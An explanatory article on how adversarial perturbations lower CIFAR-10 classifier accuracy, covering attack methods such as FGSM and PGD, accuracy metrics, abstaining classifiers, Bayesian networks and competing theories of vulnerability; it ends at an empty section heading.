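# The accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers under adversarial noise, with and without defences

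## Background: CIFAR-10, adversarial noise and how accuracy is counted

Adversarial noise, or an adversarial perturbation, is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but a network that labelled the original correctly may mislabel it, often with high confidence. Much of the research on this problem uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and much of it concerns defences. Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis (MMLDA) trains a network so that its internal representations of pictures cluster around fixed class centres that are as far apart as possible. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most frequent answer, or no answer if the vote is too close. An accuracy figure for any such defence means little without knowing how large a change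 the attacker could make, what the attacker knew, and how the researchers counted refusals to answer.

### The images and the network

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed it to evaluate generative models (programs that produce pictures), and it became widely used to test classification later. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images from each class. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as a byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 so that the values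 run from 0 to 1.

A network that classifies these images has two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns the 3,072 numbers x into a shorter list of features z through many nonlinear layers. The second is a single linear layer that computes a score for each class from z. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018), which introduced MMLDA, writes these scores as Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. A softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest number. MMLDA changes only the linear layer and the target for the features, so it works with many kinds of feature extractor.

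Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

Suppose the attacker replaces x with x′. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of defended networks, count the change as a successful adversarial perturbation if it meets two conditions:

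‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and the classifier's label for x′ is not y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ = x′ − x, and two norms account for most of the work on CIFAR-10:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| among the 3,072 entries

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

An L∞ budget limits how much an attacker can change each pixel value, but not how many values they can change. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few.

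RobustBench fixes ε at 8/255 for L∞ and at 0.5 for L2, on the scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ setting is much the more common: Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard under L∞ and 20 under L2. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value move by 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. If the attacker uses all of it on every value, the L2 length of the change is

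√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = 55.43 × 0.03137 ≈ 1.74,

about three and a half times the L2 budget. Yet the L2 budget permits some changes that the L∞ budget forbids. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 may move a single pixel value by half its range, sixteen times the L∞ cap, but has only about 2.3/255 per value when spreading the change evenly. Accuracy under one norm therefore does not convert into accuracy under the other. The difference matters for randomised smoothing, whose standard guarantees hold in the L2 norm: to cover every L∞ change of 8/255, such a guarantee needs a radius of 1.74.

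Papers also measure ε on different pixel scales, which causes confusion. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, so it gives ε as 8 where papers using values from 0 to 1 give 8/255 or 0.031. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images first rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so its 0.1 is on neither scale.

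The thresholds, including 8/255, are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from earlier work, on the understanding that changes of that size leave an image's true label unchanged. Some limit is necessary because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises even 8/255 as unrealistically strong, and reports that simple detectors identify images altered by that much almost perfectly. Another criticism is that real attackers need not respect any norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but defends the norms as a minimum test, on the grounds that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost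 certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Passing the test does not show that a classifier would withstand those attacks.

### One step, and many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack that uses the network's gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by the full budget:

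x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were a linear function of the image, this change would raise the loss as much as an L∞ budget allows, because each value contributes most when it moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss.

A classifier small enough to work by hand shows the step. Take "images" of four pixel values, two classes, +1 and −1, and the score s = w·x + b with w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and b = −0.1. The label is +1 when s is positive. For the image x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), whose correct label is +1,

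s = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.2,

and the classifier is right. With the logistic loss L = log(1 + e^(−s)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to x is −w/(1 + e^s), here −0.45 × w = (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35, 0.90). Its signs are (−, +, −, +). At ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 the attacker obtains

x′ = (0.4686, 0.4314, 0.2686, 0.6314).

The score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.0314 × 8 ≈ 0.251) to about −0.051, which flips the label to −1. No pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so no other change within the budget lowers the score further.

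In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original, and implementations also keep values within the valid pixel range. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

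Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. Pang and colleagues tested MMLDA with a similar attack, the basic iterative method, which starts from the unaltered image and takes r steps of size ε/r. Those steps add up to only ε, so a pixel value that first moves the wrong way cannot then reach the opposite edge of its allowed range. With a budget of 8, twenty steps of 2 are more than enough to reverse and reach it. Poorly chosen settings can make an attack find fewer errors, so a defence looks stronger than it is.

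### What the attacker knows

Computing any of the gradients above requires the network's parameters. A white-box attacker has these, and also knows the architecture and how any defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. But if a defence draws fresh random noise for every input, as randomised smoothing does, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values drawn.

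A black-box attacker lacks the network's parameters and must work from queries or a substitute network, which can make the attack much weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images attacked with PGD, then tested it with seven-step PGD from several sources. The network labelled 87.3% of the test images correctly with no attack, 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a version trained only on unaltered images. Testing with only the last of these attacks would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

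### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The undefended wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on the 10,000 test images in 2017. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%.

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and probably none exists) even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead run a stated attack at a stated budget and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the classifier on images where this one failed. RobustBench uses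 AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to keep the bound comparable between networks. Certified methods give a lower bound, which is the share of images for which they prove that no permitted change causes an error.

An image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also counts against robust accuracy, since the attacker may leave it unchanged. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, often measured only on images that the classifier originally got right. If a network labels 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack turns 93 of those into errors, robust accuracy is 2% and the attack success rate is 93/95, or 98%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified for an altered one to count as an adversarial example.

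### Right, wrong and unanswered

A classifier that may abstain has a third outcome. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a pair: an ordinary classifier f, and a selection function g that decides for each input whether to release f's label or return "don't know". Often g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Write C for the number of correct answers, E for errors and N for all inputs, including those without an answer. Then

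coverage = (C + E) / N

accuracy on answered inputs = C / (C + E)

accuracy on all inputs = C / N = coverage × accuracy on answered inputs

When the classifier always answers, the two accuracies coincide. Otherwise they can be far apart. Take two invented classifiers and the same 100 attacked images:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Accuracy on answered inputs | Accuracy on all inputs |
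|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May abstain | 18 | 2 | 80 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

A paper could truthfully report the abstaining classifier's accuracy under attack as 90% of the images it answered or 18% of all images, and would report 98% if it counted every refusal as a successful defence. Which classifier is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns none and a wrong answer loses k points, the abstaining classifier scores 18 − 2k and the other scores 60 − 40k. The scores are equal at k ≈ 1.1, and for larger k the abstaining classifier scores higher despite its 80 refusals.

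Abstaining can never raise accuracy on all inputs, because it can remove a correct answer but cannot create one. It can raise accuracy on answered inputs, though. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a classifier that answers only the input it is most confident about, gets it right, and scores 100%. If a classifier answers nothing, its accuracy on answered inputs is 0/0, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets to zero by convention.

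Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment shows this trade-off on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Their network was 93.54% accurate when it classified every image. With a threshold meant to limit errors to 1% of the images it classified, it classified 78.56% of a held-out half of the test set and got 0.92% of those wrong. Accuracy on the classified images rose to 99.08%, while accuracy on all images fell to 0.7856 × 0.9908, or 77.8%. For every hundred images, the threshold removed about six wrong answers and about sixteen right ones.

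## Measured accuracy of undefended networks under attack

Under a white-box attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the accuracy of an undefended network is close to zero. The figures below come from four sets of experiments. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained two undefended residual networks, one ten times wider than the other, and attacked them on all 10,000 test images. The RobustBench leaderboard includes one undefended network as its last entry. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) and *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) report undefended baselines for comparison with their own defences.

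| Source | Network | Attack | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | ResNet | FGSM, 1 step | L∞, 8/255 | 92.7% | 27.5% |
| | | PGD, 7 steps | L∞, 8/255 | | 1.2% |
| | | PGD, 20 steps | L∞, 8/255 | | 0.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet | FGSM, 1 step | L∞, 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% |
| | | PGD, 7 steps | L∞, 8/255 | | 4.1% |
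| | | PGD, 20 steps | L∞, 8/255 | | 3.5% |
| RobustBench | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack (four attacks) | L∞, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Pinot and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | L∞, 7.65/255 | 95.8% | 38.4% |
| | | C&W, 60 steps | L2, seeks a small change | | 3.4% |
| | | EAD, 60 steps | L1, seeks a small change | | 3.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | FGSM, 1 step | L∞, 8/255 | 92.24% | 15.56% |
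| | | PGD | L∞, 8/255 | | 5.27% |

Every figure in the last column is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the RobustBench network, the bound is almost as low as possible, because AutoAttack found an error-causing change for practically every test image. The small accuracies left in the other networks are probably due more to limits of the attacks than to robustness. For instance, Wang and colleagues' results table doesn't list the number of PGD steps, so it doesn't show how strong the attack was.

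The accuracy of their 2025 baseline falls almost as far as that of the 2017 networks, and the problem also occurs on other datasets. At the same budget, PGD cut the accuracy of their undefended networks from 74.01% to 8.32% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and from 96.09% to 8.84% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Pinot and colleagues report 38.4% accuracy under PGD, about ten times that of similar networks. A smaller budget hardly explains the difference, since theirs was 0.06 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which is 7.65/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. Nor were the steps obviously too short, since 20 steps of 0.006 add up to twice the budget. The same network fell to about 3.5% under C&W and EAD, but these attacks search for a small change in the L2 and L1 norms instead of filling an L∞ budget, so the three results are not directly comparable. Still, the PGD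 attack was most likely much weaker than the budget allowed.

### One step against many

The two networks of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 27.5% and 32.7% of images after a single gradient step (FGSM). Recomputing the gradient over seven steps lowered accuracy to 1.2% and 4.1%, and going from seven steps to twenty changed little. Adding a small random shift before the single step lowered accuracy under FGSM to 19.6% and 25.1%, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is not always the best guide to where the loss is high.

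Repeating an attack from different starting points also makes its result depend much less on chance. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. An undefended network thus has many different adversarial perturbations around a typical image, all about equally damaging, and one run of PGD is usually enough to find one.

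Testing with a one-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse in accuracy. When the same researchers trained the wide network on FGSM images, it correctly labelled 95.1% of test images attacked with one-step FGSM, but 0.0% of those attacked with seven-step PGD.

### Why accuracy falls below 10%

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing scores 10%. An attack can push accuracy below that because it uses the correct label to choose its changes. Raising the loss lowers the probability the network gives to the correct class, and the attack succeeds once any of the nine wrong classes has a higher probability. If every image has a permitted change that achieves this, accuracy is zero.

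A classifier that answers "cat" for every image scores 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, because 1,000 of the 10,000 images are cats. No attack can reduce this accuracy, since the answer does not depend on the pixels. Mądry and colleagues saw networks with too little capacity settle on one fixed class in this way when trained on PGD images. Pinot and colleagues explain that with enough random noise, a classifier's output approaches a uniform guess, and its error rate is then the same with and without an attack. An undefended network that scores 0% under attack is less robust than these useless classifiers because its answers depend on the image, and the attacker can exploit that dependence.

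The attacker does not need to know the correct labels. They can alter each image so that the network changes the label it first gave. If the network was right on 95% of the images and every attack succeeds, it will get all of those wrong. Only the other 5% could change to the correct label by chance, so accuracy would be at most 5%.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

For each test image x there is a smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Write its size as r(x), with r(x) = 0 if the classifier is wrong already. Then

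robust accuracy at budget ε = share of test images with r(x) > ε,

which can only fall as ε rises. For the four-pixel classifier in the background section, r is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2/8 = 0.025, or about 6.4/255. That image survives a budget of 6/255 and fails at 7/255.

An attack such as PGD tests one value of ε at a time. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, proposed a white-box attack that searches directly for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. The size of each change it finds is an upper bound on r(x), so one run over the test set gives an upper bound on accuracy at every ε.

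The L∞ measurements in the table all sit at or near 8/255, which leaves the published series with two firm points:

| L∞ budget | RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.78% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls to zero by 8/255, an average loss of almost 12 percentage points for each 1/255. These figures are not enough to tell whether most of the loss comes by 1/255 or 2/255, or only after 4/255. Results at the conventional budget of 8/255 are little help, because a network that had already reached zero at 2/255 would have the same leaderboard entry.

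Mądry and colleagues observe that the loss is often close to linear over the permitted region when ε is smaller, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. The gap between one-step and repeated attacks should therefore narrow. They also found that wider undefended networks resist one-step attacks somewhat better, and this advantage is larger at smaller ε. Two undefended networks that both score zero at 8/255 may therefore differ in accuracy at 1/255.

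### Random noise

Robust accuracy measures performance under the worst change within the budget, which may be very unlike a typical one. If each pixel value in the four-pixel classifier's input moves by exactly 8/255, up or down with equal probability, there are 16 possible patterns. A pattern must lower the score by more than 0.2 to flip the label. The worst pattern lowers it by 0.251, but reversing the change to even the pixel with the smallest weight reduces the drop to 0.188, so only the worst pattern succeeds. The classifier is therefore right about 94% of the time under this random noise and never right under attack, though each pixel value moves equally far in both cases.

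RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 73.46% on images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, a drop of 21 points. Adversarial changes too small for most people to notice reduced its accuracy to zero. The comparison does not test random noise at 8/255, because the corruptions are not held to that limit and many visibly alter the picture.

Networks can also learn to tolerate far more noise than the attacker's budget. Pinot and colleagues trained one with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was about 64/255, eight times the usual L∞ budget, and it still classified 82.4% of noisy test images correctly. Because this network was trained on such noise, the result is little evidence of how an undefended network would perform.

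The loss measurements of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with these comparisons. Along the line between two adversarial points found by PGD, the loss stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the permitted region. Gradient steps easily find damaging changes from almost any starting point, but random sampling seldom does. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) bases a training method on this distinction, which aims to produce predictors that withstand most perturbations instead of all of them.

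An accuracy of 0% under attack is not an estimate of how often a network will fail in use, because in the experiments an attacker with full knowledge of the network alters every image. How often that happens in practice depends on who has both access to the system and a reason to attack it. When nobody is attacking, accuracy on clean and corrupted images is a much better guide.

### Perturbations made on another network

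Mądry and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on separately trained networks transfer to an undefended one. They computed the perturbations with seven-step PGD at 8/255. Each percentage below is the undefended network's accuracy.

| Target | Perturbations from the target itself | From another ordinary ResNet | From another ordinary wide ResNet | From a PGD-trained wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
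| ResNet | 1.2% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 75.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 79.7% |

Withholding the parameters gives an undefended network very little protection if the attacker can train a similar network. A multi-step attack computed on a substitute lowers accuracy more than a single-step attack computed on the target itself, which left the ResNet at 27.5%. Mądry and colleagues caution that networks of related design, trained in the same way, are probably the worst case for transfer. Attacks may transfer between such networks partly because their gradients are similar. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gradients of two separately trained copies were somewhat correlated.

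The 0.0% is lower than the wide network's accuracy when the attack used its own gradients, which was 4.1% with seven steps and 3.5% with twenty. FGSM gave the same odd ordering, with 21.3% for perturbations from a separate wide network and 32.7% for the network's own. An attacker with full knowledge of a network can also use any attack that requires less knowledge, so the 3.5% was a loose upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack. Rounding may be the cause, because the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. This stalls an attack that uses that network's gradients, but not one that uses a separate network less confident about the same image.

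The last column shows that the size of a perturbation alone determines little of its effect. Those perturbations had the same budget and followed a real network's gradients, but that network had been adversarially trained and evidently relied on different features of the images. They lowered the accuracy of the undefended targets by only 16 or 17 points.

### Bayesian networks

An ordinary network has one setting of its weights θ. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings, the posterior, which gives more weight to those that fit the training data well, and it averages their predictions:

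p(y | x) = E_θ[ p(y | x, θ) ]

Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many weight settings, could plausibly resist attacks better. The settings should agree on familiar images and may disagree on strange ones, so disagreement could reveal an attack. Their gradients may also cancel in the average, which would leave a gradient attack with no direction to follow. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) and earlier work by Carbone and colleagues (2020) develop this second argument. With unlimited data, the averaged gradient vanishes at realistic images, and both studies reported experiments in which Bayesian networks withstood FGSM and PGD.

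Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the theory but dispute the experiments. They found implementation errors in the code behind several claims of robustness, and could not reproduce the robustness after correcting them. They also tested a regularisation method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, using both its original attack settings and standard ones, and found no significant gain. The theory does not establish the claimed robustness either, because it concerns a limit that no finite training set reaches. In addition, a gradient that vanishes at an image makes adversarial perturbations harder to find from there, but does not prove that none exist.

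Attacking an average properly takes some care. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions first and then taking the gradient of the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L( E_θ[p(· | x, θ)], y ) )

Some papers average the gradients of the separate losses instead, which is a weaker attack for convex losses such as cross-entropy. Take three weight settings that give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001. The third is already hopelessly wrong, and it drives the average of the three losses up to about 4.7. But the averaged probability is 0.6, so the Bayesian network still gives the right answer, and the loss that matters is only −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. For cross-entropy, the gradient of that loss works out as

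Σₖ (pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇ₓ(−log pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability that setting k gives to the correct label. The attack thus puts half its weight on each of the two settings that are still right and almost none on the third. Averaging the separate gradients would give the third setting a full third of the weight, although fooling it further gains nearly nothing.

Feng and colleagues then trained Bayesian networks with four methods and attacked them on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Three methods approximate the posterior: Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and two forms of variational inference, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. The fourth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, samples the posterior exactly if it runs long enough, and researchers treat it as the gold standard. None of the networks withstood even fairly simple PGD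 attacks. In a smaller comparison on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Blaas (2021) likewise found no difference in robustness between an ordinary network and one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Rejecting images with uncertain predictions did not stop the attacks either. Feng and colleagues let the networks reject an image when the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, was too high. Attacks designed only to cause errors, not to lower the uncertainty, defeated this check. In a test where the network should have accepted CIFAR-10 images and rejected images of house numbers, perturbations made it reject mainly the CIFAR-10 images.

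The failure of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is evidence against blaming the Bayesian approach's poor results on approximate posteriors, but only for small networks. The method is practical up to a few hundred thousand parameters, far fewer than a wide residual network has. For the architectures that reach 95% on CIFAR-10, the negative evidence therefore covers only approximate posteriors, and an exact posterior might behave differently.

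## Why small perturbations are enough: theory and the experiments that test it

Researchers still disagree about why changes as small as 8/255 per pixel value can take an undefended network from about 95% accuracy to zero. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli reviewed the proposed explanations in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) and found no consensus. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues expect several causes to contribute. That is plausible because the explanations answer somewhat different questions, such as how tiny changes can add up to a large one and why training produces a network that is sensitive to them.

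### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the simplest account in 2014. Suppose a score is a linear function w·x of d pixel values, with weights of typical size m. As in the four-pixel example earlier, the worst change moves every pixel value by ε and all the effects add up:

worst-case shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) ≈ εmd

If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about εm√d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the worst-case shift is about 96m and the random one about 1.7m, a ratio of √3,072, or about 55. With only four values, the ratio would be 2. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail against adversarial noise that changes each value by the same amount.

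Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for small perturbations to fool them, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the test set, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. They also moved one MNIST digit along the attack direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores changed in long straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over wide stretches. That persistence is hard to reconcile with an earlier suggestion that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, like rational numbers among the reals.

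Two further experiments on MNIST fit the linear account. In the first, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%, while training on FGSM images cut it to 17.9%. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights, so a network trained on it rarely encounters the damaging direction. In the second experiment, which tested transfer, a deep network and a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label for 84.6% of the images they both misclassified. A radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear model whose confidence falls with distance from a few stored centres, matched the deep network's label for only 54.3% of the images both misclassified.

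Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument from dimension. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to d, but so does the score w·x, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies d by about 50. A linear classifier made 2.7% errors at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier more fragile.

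They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier gives almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel that would also make a person hesitate between the classes.

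Despite this criticism, the factor of 55 still holds as a comparison between chosen and random changes. It does not establish that a chosen change will flip the label, which depends on how far the score starts from the boundary. If every pixel is strong evidence for the class, as in the black-and-white problem, the score grows with d at the same rate as the attack. But if a classifier uses thousands of pixels that are each only weakly related to the class, its score may exceed the boundary by an amount closer to m√d. That margin is enough to classify ordinary images reliably, but too small to withstand an attack of size εmd.

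### Where deep networks depart from linearity

A network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of images into regions within which its scores are exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute every region that a straight line crosses, and applied it to lines between test images and their FGSM versions.

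Sotoudeh and Thakur found that these lines cross many regions, usually more than lines of the same length in a random direction do. This contradicts the strictest form of the linear explanation, which requires both ends of each line to be in one region. A weaker form requires only that the slope stay roughly constant from region to region, but the gradient along the lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

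One-step attacks can succeed despite this because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the attack direction only needs a positive dot product with the gradient, provided the step is long enough. The gap between one-step and repeated attacks roughly indicates how much the curvature matters. For the smaller undefended network of Mądry and colleagues, a linear approximation was good enough to cause errors on most images, but the network misclassified about a quarter of the images only under repeated steps. Salvatore and colleagues treat this gap as evidence against the linear explanation.

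A more serious problem for the "too linear" diagnosis is that networks trained to resist attack are more linear near an image than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they cross up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in the input, though the experiment doesn't settle which property causes the other. The result makes sense if the vulnerability comes from steepness, because a small perturbation can change a score a lot when the score is steep or bends sharply, but not when it is linear and nearly flat.

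Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that less linear models would do better. Their RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of digits perturbed with FGSM, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. They could not reproduce this low confidence in deeper networks. Every model with enough of the required non-linearity to resist attack also fitted its training data badly.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

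In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well where it cuts through this sheet and still run almost parallel to it, so that every image is close to the wrong side.

A two-dimensional example shows how a classifier can label every point correctly and still have a boundary very close to the data. Let the classes lie at x₁ = +1 and x₁ = −1, and let x₂ never exceed 0.001 in size. The signs of x₁ and x₁ + 30x₂ both give the correct class for every point, since the extra term contributes at most 0.03. But the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first boundary and 1/√(1 + 30²) ≈ 0.033 from the second. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary doesn't reduce accuracy, so testing on ordinary data won't reveal the tilt.

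A classifier may tilt in this way to fit a few awkward training examples. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights produced a boundary close to the one midway between the class averages, and adversarial examples were weakest there. A very weak penalty let the classifier overfit and produced strong adversarial examples. This account improves on the linear one by predicting which linear classifiers will be fragile. It is less complete for deep networks because it implies that adversarial perturbations push images off the sheet of realistic images, while Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist on that sheet.

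### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered how often a classifier mislabels copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. If the decision boundary is flat, σ and the fraction of copies mislabelled, μ, determine the boundary's distance from the image.

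Let r be the distance from the clean image to the boundary. Noise that runs along the boundary cannot change the label, so only the component perpendicular to it matters. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of d. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when this number exceeds r, so

μ = Φ(−r/σ), and therefore r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and r is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√3,072 ≈ 5.54. An error rate of one in a hundred at a distance of 5.54 thus implies an error at 0.23, more than twenty times closer.

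This distance is less than half the conventional L2 budget of 0.5. For a flat boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate in the same noise would have to be Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. For the stricter L∞ budget of 8/255, if the weights are all of similar size, the boundary must be 1.74 away in L2 distance and the error rate must be below one in 10⁶⁷, which is too low to measure by sampling. A network can therefore make almost no errors in random noise and still be far from robust to adversarial noise.

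The calculation assumes a flat boundary, which deep networks do not have. Ford and colleagues tested how well its prediction holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies produce errors, and compared it with an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat boundary predicts. Ford and colleagues concluded that the nearest errors are about as close as the networks' performance in noise implies. On this view, the loss of accuracy under attack is a consequence of imperfect generalisation, and a method that reduces errors in noise should also move the boundary further from the images. Randomised smoothing relies on a theorem whose formula has the same form as the flat-boundary prediction.

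### When adversarial examples are inevitable

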